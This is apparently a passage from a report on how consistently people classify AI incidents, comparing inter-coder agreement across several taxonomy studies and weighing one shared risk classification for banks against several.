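Kappa is (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is the share of incidents that two people label alike and C is the share they would label alike by chance. If two people agree on 80 percent of incidents and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha uses a similar scale, and researchers conventionally want it above 0.8 before they draw firm conclusions.

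The largest of these studies, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), classified 1,331 incidents involving children and AI. Two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for what had failed. The gap is small, but it is in the direction the credit case would suggest, with outcomes easier to classify than causes. The distinction between improper and malicious use, which depends on what someone intended, was among those that caused the most disagreement.

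The cause of an incident can be hard to classify. In one case coded by Jiao and colleagues, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded this as a robustness failure, but noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. Another coder could reasonably have called that the main failure.

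Some agreement scores are higher, but they come from easier tests. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and one engineer chose the same class for all 20 incidents in a sample. Two people who normally agree only 86 percent of the time would still match on all 20 about once in 20 attempts. The author and engineer also agreed partly because they avoided the question of cause. Where an AI system had invented legal advice, both labelled the case by its consequence, legal liability, and not by its mechanism.

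An average can also hide a category that people do not understand. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how organisations respond to incidents, two annotators had an overall kappa of 0.76 but only 0.17 for protections against conflicts of interest. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) is closest in subject to the policy frameworks because it classifies AI security incidents. Three of its authors tagged five incidents, and their sets of tags overlapped by 71 percent on average. Five incidents are too few to show which categories caused disagreement, and the three taggers had helped design the classification system.

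None of these tests used TC260's, the EU's or NIST's categories. A fairly cheap study could give 20 bank risk officers the same 50 incident reports and ask them to apply each framework. The overlap between "robustness" and "adversarial attack" in TC260's framework would be a good place to look for disagreement.

### One classification or several?

The best argument for one shared classification is that people now use the same word for different risks. A vendor can call a credit model robust because it performed well in a simulated recession, because it resisted applications crafted to fool it, or because it has a backup system. A bank that buys models in several countries has to check which meaning applies each time. Shared terms would also let banks pool their incident records and learn whether, for example, poisoning is rare or just rarely detected.

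Gekker and colleagues include harmonised terminology among their priorities for AI security. The experts they consulted did not rank it in the top ten, but they ranked sharing information about incidents second. Sharing that information well is hard if one bank calls an incident a "robustness failure" and another calls the same kind of incident an "attack".

The argument for keeping several classifications is that their users have different jobs. Galdon Clavell and colleagues distinguish four ways of organising risks (by what can go wrong, stage of development, source and ethical principle) and argue that auditors, developers and policymakers need different ones. In the bank, a fraud investigator wants to know whether the applicant cheated, an engineer whether to retrain the model, and a lawyer which duty applies. Slattery and colleagues found that their own repository needed two taxonomies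 because lists of causes and lists of harms did not fit into one.

This second argument is a stronger defence of the headings, but it does not justify using one word in three senses. Banks and regulators could keep their own categories and still record the same basic facts about each incident: what changed, when, whether anyone did it on purpose, and what evidence supports each answer. A bank that could not explain a bad loan would enter "unknown" for the cause. If it later found 50 invented loans in the training data, it could update that one record, and the lawyer, the engineer and the fraud investigator could each reclassify the bad loan for their own purposes.
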